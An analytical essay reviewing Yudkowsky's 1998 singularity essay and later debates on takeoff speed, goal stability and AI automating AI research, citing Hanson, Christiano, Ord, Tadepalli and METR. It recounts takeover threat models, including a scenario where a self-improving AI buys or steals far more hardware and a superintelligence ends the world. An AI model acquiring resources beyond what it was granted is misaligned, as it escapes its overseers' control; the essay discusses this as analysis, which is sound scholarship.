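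The pill argument covers only minds that can tell what a change will do to them. In *What I Think, If Not Why* (2008), Yudkowsky expected a carelessly built AI to improve itself haphazardly at first, with its values perhaps drifting. Once it could guarantee the results of its changes, its values would stop changing. This would explain how the world could get a park-bench maker that nobody chose to build. In a comment on *My Naturalistic Awakening*, Roko objected that he had seen no evidence that self-modifying minds tend to become maximisers of a fixed utility function. Yudkowsky answered that he did not regard humans as such maximisers. This leaves open how far the argument applies to an AI with muddled or conflicting goals.

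Yudkowsky also calls everything he wrote in 2002 or earlier "completely obsolete". Taken literally, this includes the essay's argument for a sudden jump, but the same page presents Good's intelligence explosion as the central issue, and he was still predicting a fast one in 2008. These positions are consistent because whether a program can keep improving itself depends on its design, its hardware and how hard the next improvement is, and greater intelligence is useful for almost any goal, even making benches. The retraction therefore neither supports nor weakens Hanson's objections.

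Whether a superintelligence keeps its original goals affects what people should do about a jump in intelligence. In 1998, Yudkowsky thought that almost any superintelligence would be good enough and that it should arrive as soon as possible. But if a superintelligence keeps its goals, the first one to improve itself may determine everyone's future, so its makers have to get those goals right beforehand.

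### Sixteen ways to live alongside it

The essay's second part lists sixteen reasons why people might survive in something like their present world. Yudkowsky called them "Zone Barriers", after a novel by Vinge in which superhuman thought is possible only at the fringes of the galaxy. Many of the reasons come from science fiction. He gave each one a rough label instead of a number.

Yudkowsky rated only two possibilities as moderately probable. One is "leakage", where our universe is a poor home for superintelligences but easy to escape, so they leave at once. Nielsen had suggested something similar in his colloquium comment, that superintelligent machines might occupy a niche we don't use, much as humans and bacteria can both claim to dominate the Earth. The other possibility is that a superintelligence becomes certain that all goals have zero value and stops acting.

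Two more entries have a low probability. In one, every superintelligence gives a quintillionth of its capacity to the species that created it, because about one species in a quintillion can check how earlier superintelligences behaved before creating its own. One of the three "slightly plausible" entries is a long stall in the AI's progress, which leaves mildly superhuman beings living among us. Four entries are "not plausible", including Vinge's own zones.

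The last entry, "weird motivations", is one of five that Yudkowsky rated "very slightly plausible". Here superintelligences keep essentially arbitrary goals, perhaps even ones that humans programmed into them. He called this totally improbable and incredibly dangerous, and warned that nobody must try it. He later changed this judgement more completely than any other in the essay. By the end of 2002, he thought a superintelligence would keep whatever goals it ended up with, and that people's survival depended on choosing those goals well.

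### Is running a program the same as understanding it?

Yudkowsky went further than Vinge's "much harder to understand" and called the singularity "beyond our comprehension". One of his two reasons was a "complexity barrier", meaning that some processes are too complicated for a human brain to understand.

Sullivan disagreed, and thought that nothing a superintelligence did could be beyond us in principle. His reason was that a universal Turing machine, a simple abstract computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape, can run any program, and people seem able to do the same with pencil and paper. He compared us and a superintelligence to an old computer and a newer one with more memory and speed, whereas a difference in kind would be more like that between a computer and a wristwatch.

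Yudkowsky replied with the example of a process whose output no Turing machine with fewer than a quintillion (10¹⁸) states can produce. A person with unlimited paper and time could carry out the steps. But the human brain has only about 10¹⁴ synapses, so the person could never hold the whole process in mind, and would understand it no better than silicon atoms understand the chip they make up.

This is correct, but Sullivan had already granted that some ideas might have too many parts for us to hold in memory. Even then, we might still know something useful about the whole. For example, nobody can track every molecule in a litre of air, but we can predict its pressure from a few measurements.

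Yudkowsky doubted that superintelligences would need such enormous processes, and his better argument is about short programs. A superintelligence might write code so dense that a person could read every line and still not see why it works. He pointed out that someone could train a dog to move a Turing machine's symbols without the dog understanding them. Similarly, he could simulate all of Sullivan's neurons by hand and probably never glimpse Sullivan's thoughts.

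Yudkowsky is right that simulating a process is not the same as understanding it. Someone who worked through Deep Blue's calculations on paper would get its next move without learning why the move was good. So Sullivan's appeal to universal computation doesn't show that we could understand everything. But Yudkowsky still had to show that no explanation of the move would be simple enough for a human to understand. He wrote only that there might be hard limits on how many interacting properties we can grasp at once, even in a model with a few dozen components.

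Hanson made a better argument than Sullivan. He denied that minds form a ladder on which each is baffled by those well above it. Goldfish can't understand us because they seem incapable of any abstract thought, whereas humans have general language and a developed science of mind. If new kinds of mind call for new concepts, someone can probably explain those concepts to us. Groups of people also understand and manage things too complex for any one person.

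This answer works well for the dog, which lacks language, but less well for the dense program. A group can divide up a problem only if it splits into parts that one person can understand. Engineers can usually design their own machines this way. A superintelligence would not need to design its programs that way, though it might be able to give a simplified account if it wanted to.

### What would be left to predict?

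The essay's other reason is a "simplicity barrier". Yudkowsky argued that people imagine the future by altering the present, because changing things is easier for us than rebuilding them. A superintelligence could start from nothing, and would keep an old feature only if it would have invented that feature anyway. He wrote that anyone making a claim about life after the singularity would have to be able to explain it to an AI with no built-in assumptions.

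He named three foundations of ordinary life that would disappear:

- Evolution, because a superintelligence designs better than natural selection does.
- Everyday physics, because it wastes resources. A basketball in flight uses septillions of particles that could be computing, just to trace a simple curve. A superintelligence could simulate the ball and use nearly all of that capacity for something else.
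- Game theory, the study of how agents act when their results depend on one another's choices. Yudkowsky traced most social emotions and most of human society to it. Superintelligences might not compete, or there might be only one of them. If they did compete, their methods would be either too simple to need thought or too complex to resemble human society.

Yudkowsky accepted that people might decline to change and live on in a protected world, but said they would then be outside the singularity. He thought that if they became more intelligent, they would lose the fears that make them cling to their personalities, and would rebuild themselves completely. This prediction relies on the theory of goals that he later abandoned. By the logic of Gandhi's pill, someone who values her personality would refuse an upgrade that she expected to destroy it, and look for one that would preserve it.

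Nielsen thought the debate set too high a standard for prediction. To predict something is to give different futures unequal probabilities. Nobody could be certain who would win the 1996 American presidential election, but the evidence beforehand strongly favoured Bill Clinton over Bob Dole. We can also rule some things out, since even a dominant AI probably can't send signals faster than light, and quantum mechanics forbids a machine that copies unknown quantum states. Nielsen was less sure that we could say much about politics or the economy, which are already hard to forecast today.

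Finney made a similar point about insects in the open debate. A butterfly doesn't know what humans are thinking, but its simple model of them as large animals to avoid works well enough to keep it alive.

Yudkowsky's view was closer to theirs than his slogan suggests. He limited his claim to what happens inside the singularity, and said he might bet that its visible behaviour would follow a few simple rules.

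Bostrom thought goals were the best place to look for those rules. If a superintelligence keeps the values it starts with, we can list the few values its creators are likely to choose, and predict that the world will settle into whatever state best satisfies one of them. He also expected the superintelligence to spread through space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. But even if we knew its goal was to maximise pleasure, we might not be able to work out what arrangement of matter would do that, or imagine how it would feel.

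## How the argument fared in later debates over takeoff speed

Yudkowsky gave up the essay's theory of goals within a few years, but he kept defending its account of self-improvement. In 2001 he followed the half-finished design document with *General Intelligence and Seed AI*. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) credits Yudkowsky's writing from that year with the term "recursive self-improvement".

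Yudkowsky and Hanson took up the argument again in late 2008 on the blog Overcoming Bias, where Yudkowsky presented a new version of the flat-or-sharp claim. He argued that when a mind improves its own ability to make improvements, the process should either stall or accelerate sharply. Only an exact rate of diminishing returns would produce the gradual growth in between, which he described as passing through the "soft takeoff keyhole." He expected the jump to take weeks or hours and to happen inside a single project.

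But the keyhole is quite wide, because every power of y between 0 and 1 fits through it, including the square root. Yudkowsky needed evidence that self-improving minds fall outside that range, and he couldn't get it from an argument about the shape of curves.

### From a design to a rate of return

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) stopped arguing from the design of one program and asked how much further improvement a mind gains by applying its ability to improving itself. He called this the returns on cognitive reinvestment. He wanted each side to write down its curve for these returns, so that evidence from the past could prove some of the curves wrong. Hanson had asked him for something close to this in 1998.

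Yudkowsky illustrated the question of takeoff speed with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. In a reactor, neutrons split uranium atoms, which release more neutrons. The reaction dies out if k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to, is below 1. Fermi's reactor ran at a k of 1.0006 and doubled its output every two minutes, because a small share of the neutrons were released late and slowed the reaction. With the same k and no late neutrons, its output would have doubled every tenth of a second. The speed of a runaway process therefore depends on how long each round takes as well as on how much each round produces.

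Yudkowsky described three possibilities for AI:

- An "intelligence fizzle", with k below 1. Many problems need exponentially more computing power for each further step in performance, so an AI that works on itself soon gets almost nothing back.
- An "intelligence combustion", with k slightly above 1. The world economy has grown roughly exponentially for decades, and any one AI would be a small part of it. Yudkowsky attributed this view to Hanson.
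- An "intelligence explosion", with k well above 1 and short rounds.

Yudkowsky favoured an intelligence explosion, citing evidence from human evolution. It did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so brains apparently did not become enormously harder to improve as they got better. People have since gained a great deal from farming, science and computers, but they could not use those gains to make their neurons faster or their brains bigger, whereas an AI could use its gains to improve its own mind.

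This evidence is much better than the 1998 essay's anecdote about extra neurons. But it is about how hard it was for natural selection to improve brains, and engineers may run out of good ideas at a different rate.

### What happens when each round takes time

Ord's paper, published on 28 August 2026, starts from equations like the ones Hanson and Yudkowsky had exchanged. In the versions that economists usually apply to AI, any growth faster than exponential becomes infinite at some finite date. Ord thinks this is mostly an artefact of treating improvement as continuous. In practice, an AI system has to finish building its successor before the successor can start work. He calls the length of one round the generation time. If the generation time can't fall below some minimum, only a finite number of rounds can happen before any given date, and capability stays finite however large the returns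 are.

Finite growth can still be very fast. Starting from 1, the equation y′ = y² reaches infinity at time 1. If growth instead happens in separate rounds, each adding the square of the present level, the level stays finite but rises from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then more than three million. At three months a round, these five rounds take fifteen months.

Ord's result counts against the series that ends after four years, which needs every round to take half as long as the one before, forever. He credits an early version of that series to the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff in 1985. The result does little to weaken the essay, which had left open whether growth would ever become infinite. Ord expects progress to speed up as AI takes over the research and the rounds get shorter, then to settle into a faster exponential, and finally to level off. He adds that a tenfold speed-up would be dangerous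 even if the curve kept its shape, since each year would bring a decade of progress.

### Measuring the returns

In 1998 Hanson asked why an AI's abilities should grow faster than its problems get harder, and nobody had any numbers. Economists have since estimated a quantity called r, the number of times AI software doubles in efficiency when total research effort doubles. If AI does all the research, progress accelerates when r is above 1, because each gain in efficiency supplies more than enough extra research labour to produce the next, and slows when r is below 1.

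Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, sets a new estimate beside earlier ones:

| Field | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Computer vision (two estimates) | 1.2 and 1.26 | 0.4–3.6 and 0.73–2.09 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Mainly the cost of running language models (Tadepalli) | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

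In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) work out that if r stayed at the higher figures, between 1.2 and 1.9, after full automation, and nothing else slowed progress, it would be ten times faster than today within about a year and a half.

Tadepalli's figure, a ratio of two growth rates, gives less support to the idea of an intelligence explosion. The computing power that a model needs for a fixed task falls by a factor of about 2.5 a year, while research staff at the leading companies has grown about 2.4-fold a year, so the ratio is close to one.

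Tadepalli also distinguishes efficiency from capability, which the other estimates treat as one thing. Efficiency is how much research a given amount of computing power can do on tasks that AI already handles, while capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to humans limit the overall pace of research. Improving capability alone means dividing the same computing power among more and more tasks.

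Tadepalli estimated capability from the length of task that leading models can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would need. That length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. On Tadepalli's assumptions about how research work divides into short and long tasks, each doubling automates about 60% of the work that still needs a human. Capability returns are estimated at 3.45, well above the threshold, though the range runs from 0.60 to 8.22. Both conditions held in 49% of simulations that varied all the inputs. Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion, since the data are noisy and mostly describe research by humans.

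Hanson's question now has a numerical answer, and the number is close to the threshold for an explosion. More data may not help as much as one would like. Ord points out that near the threshold a tiny difference changes the outcome, and that returns measured over a limited period can't confirm or rule out an explosion because they may rise or fall later.

### AI's share of AI research

By late 2026 the loop was no longer hypothetical. According to Chan and colleagues, Anthropic reports that AI's share of its approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. AI was doing 1% of the company's research and development largely on its own, with only broad human supervision, in March 2026 and 26% by August. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test of reproducing research results, on which AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and reached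 the top of the scale fifteen months later.

Yudkowsky's guess that AI would have an advantage in programming looks good, though the models learned from human code and automatic tests and had no purpose-built "codic cortex." So far, he has overestimated how much would follow from that advantage, since AI now writes most of the code and this has not produced a sudden jump.

AI has probably sped up AI development. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its employees. According to the summary in Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. The estimated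 speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

Faster AI progress is not by itself a sign of self-improvement. The best score on an AI capabilities index from the research group Epoch AI began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, when AI wrote very little of AI companies' code. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* links the change to reasoning models and more use of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its successes.

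Faster work doesn't translate directly into faster progress either. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates that researchers would have to work about five times as fast to double the pace of AI progress. Anthropic had estimated that doubling it would take a productivity gain roughly ten times larger than the one the company observed. Because these estimates are so far apart, nobody can infer the strength of the feedback loop from the amount of code that AI writes.

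The models are also weaker at some kinds of research than at programming. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six recent models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. On research tasks, they reused existing ideas, relied on first attempts and struggled to identify the key findings. This weakness may not last, since Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% in Hong's test, while the leaders in a test three weeks earlier by Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, averaged 65%.

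Chan and colleagues conclude that the gains from automation have not yet reached the level that would trigger an explosion, but that newer systems are probably getting close. Progress since 1998 has been neither flat nor sharp, but Yudkowsky could fairly answer that humans are still needed to complete each cycle of improvement, and that his claim was about what happens when they no longer are.

### One program or a whole industry

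Hanson mainly argued in 2008 that no single project would get very far ahead. He expected AI to improve through many small pieces, which teams could buy, sell and copy, so a team that went alone would miss out on everyone else's work. He still allowed for fast growth, having forecast in 1998 that the world economy might come to double in somewhere between a month and a year, but he expected much of the world to speed up together. Yudkowsky replied that minds with different designs can't easily swap parts, and that an AI able to rewrite itself would have less and less need to trade.

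Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, made a related case against a sudden jump in his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*. He argued that before there is an incredibly intelligent AI, there will probably be a slightly worse one that has already transformed the world. He defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year, compared with about 3% now.

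Yudkowsky answered in September 2021, in comments that open a long exchange with Christiano. He agreed that there is always an earlier, slightly worse version, but thought it might not matter. His examples were a nuclear pile that fell just short of a chain reaction an hour before the pile that worked, and chimpanzees, which have at least 95% of the technology of the human brain but far less than 10% of our effect on the world.

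In his essay, Christiano responded to the chimpanzee argument. He argued that evolution did not select apes for usefulness, whereas people building AI are trying to make it useful, so its usefulness should rise more smoothly. Yudkowsky thought this explained away the difference between apes and humans. He argued that if a few genetic changes to an ape could open up so many new abilities at once, such steps exist, and AI researchers may come across one too.

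Yudkowsky also argued that regulation and institutions would keep weaker AI from noticeably raising economic output. He said people could already design a vaccine in a day, and that bureaucracy took up the rest of the time. He expected world output to stay on trend until an AI powerful enough to ignore these obstacles ended the world.

This makes Christiano's test hard to use in advance. World output is nowhere near doubling in four years. Yudkowsky predicted this, but Christiano would also expect it if the really powerful systems are still some way off. The development of AI itself fits Christiano's view better. Yudkowsky said in 2021 that GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of the previous year, had a "weirdly shallow kind of generality". Its successors became useful for one kind of work after another over several years, and a large industry grew up around them long before anyone had a superintelligence.

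No developer has pulled away from the others, either, which is roughly what Hanson would have expected. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports that the top scores on Epoch's index are 166 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for another OpenAI model.

A leading company could pull further ahead if AI does more of the research. A three-month lead is modest at today's pace, but if automation made the leader's progress ten times faster before its rivals could do the same, it would make two and a half years of progress, at today's pace, in those three months. Companies can also keep their best models and those models' discoveries to themselves, and a lab that automates its own research has a strong reason to do so. Hanson's argument depends on improvements continuing to spread.

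### Hardware and experiments

The essay assumed that an AI's computing power would stay fixed until the AI was intelligent enough to increase it. In practice, companies built better AI largely by using more computing power. Tadepalli adopts an estimate that 46% of the growth in the length of tasks AI models can complete came from better software and the rest from more computing power. By that estimate, a basement project that couldn't add computing power would have missed more than half of the growth.

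By 2013, Yudkowsky had loosened the assumption that an AI would have to wait for more hardware until it could design its own. In his explosion scenario, the AI buys or steals access to far more hardware. In a scenario he sketched for Christiano in 2021, a company's AI improves itself and stalls, then goes much further after the excited developers give it ten times the computing power. The 1998 essay had allowed for a stall followed by an outside boost.

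There is still a good case that software alone could set off a jump, because a lab can use a better program almost immediately, while new chips take years to design and manufacture. Chan and colleagues calculate that if AI systems matched expert researchers and cost about as much to run as today's systems, a single leading company's existing computing power could run the equivalent of millions of top researchers. Lorica reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the recent speed-up at Anthropic. Tadepalli and other economists now hold hardware fixed in their models, as Yudkowsky did, to test whether software alone can produce runaway growth.

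But researchers have to test their ideas, and the tests need computers. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) show that a software-only explosion is at least possible if extra thinking can readily replace experiments. If it can't, computing power limits useful research no matter how many automated researchers a lab runs. An explosion would then need past progress to make new progress so much easier that a fixed team of humans could have set one off without AI.

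The evidence on which case applies is mixed. Chan and colleagues write that the limited evidence weighs against a software-only explosion if experiments have to grow along with the largest models. But researchers can already learn some things about large models from very small ones, and better methods might let them learn more. A large training run can also take three months or longer. Labs can save time by improving an existing model instead of training a new one, but nobody knows how much.

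The essay's most serious omission is the time it takes to test improvements. Yudkowsky imagined a program that could inspect its code, see a better way to write it and run the result. A modern model's abilities are mostly in billions of numbers set by training, and the only way to find out whether a new training method works is usually to try it. That kind of improvement can't happen in a "fraction of a second", though a jump over several months is still possible.

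### Yudkowsky's forecasts

In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022), the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel argued that Yudkowsky's record gives readers little reason to defer to him. As late as 1999, when he was about twenty, Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology to arrive by 2010 and to wipe out humanity by default. In 2001 he expected his institute's AI to surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, most likely around 2008 or 2010. Garfinkel also criticised Yudkowsky's confidence in 2008 that AI would make a sudden jump in capability, in one place and without much computing power.

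Yudkowsky's defenders replied that originality matters more than calibration. Someone who notices an important problem decades early may be more valuable than someone who gives sensible odds on questions everyone is already asking, and original thinkers usually make some bad guesses. They have a point, since machines that improve machines were a fringe subject in 1998 and companies now plan to build them. But Garfinkel was writing about whether to trust Yudkowsky's probabilities. Originality is a reason to read him, but his failed dates count against his claims about how fast something will happen.

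One of Yudkowsky's later guesses also turned out to be wrong. In the 2013 explosion scenario, the AI improves itself enormously before it can predict protein structures, an ability it then uses to build nanotechnology. AlphaFold 2, a specialised program from Google DeepMind, largely solved that prediction problem in 2020 without improving itself.

Yudkowsky did better on mathematics. In late 2021 he and Christiano estimated the probability that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Yudkowsky said at least 16%, and Christiano about 8%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025. This is weak evidence, because it is a single result and the two estimates differed only by a factor of about two, but it suggests that Christiano's expectation of smoother progress had made him too cautious about how soon particular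 abilities would arrive.

By 2025, the speed of takeoff had become less important to Yudkowsky's case. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published that year, he and Nate Soares argue that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, because its makers could not choose its goals. Their argument does not depend on a sudden jump, since a slower takeoff would give people more time to notice this problem but would not solve it.
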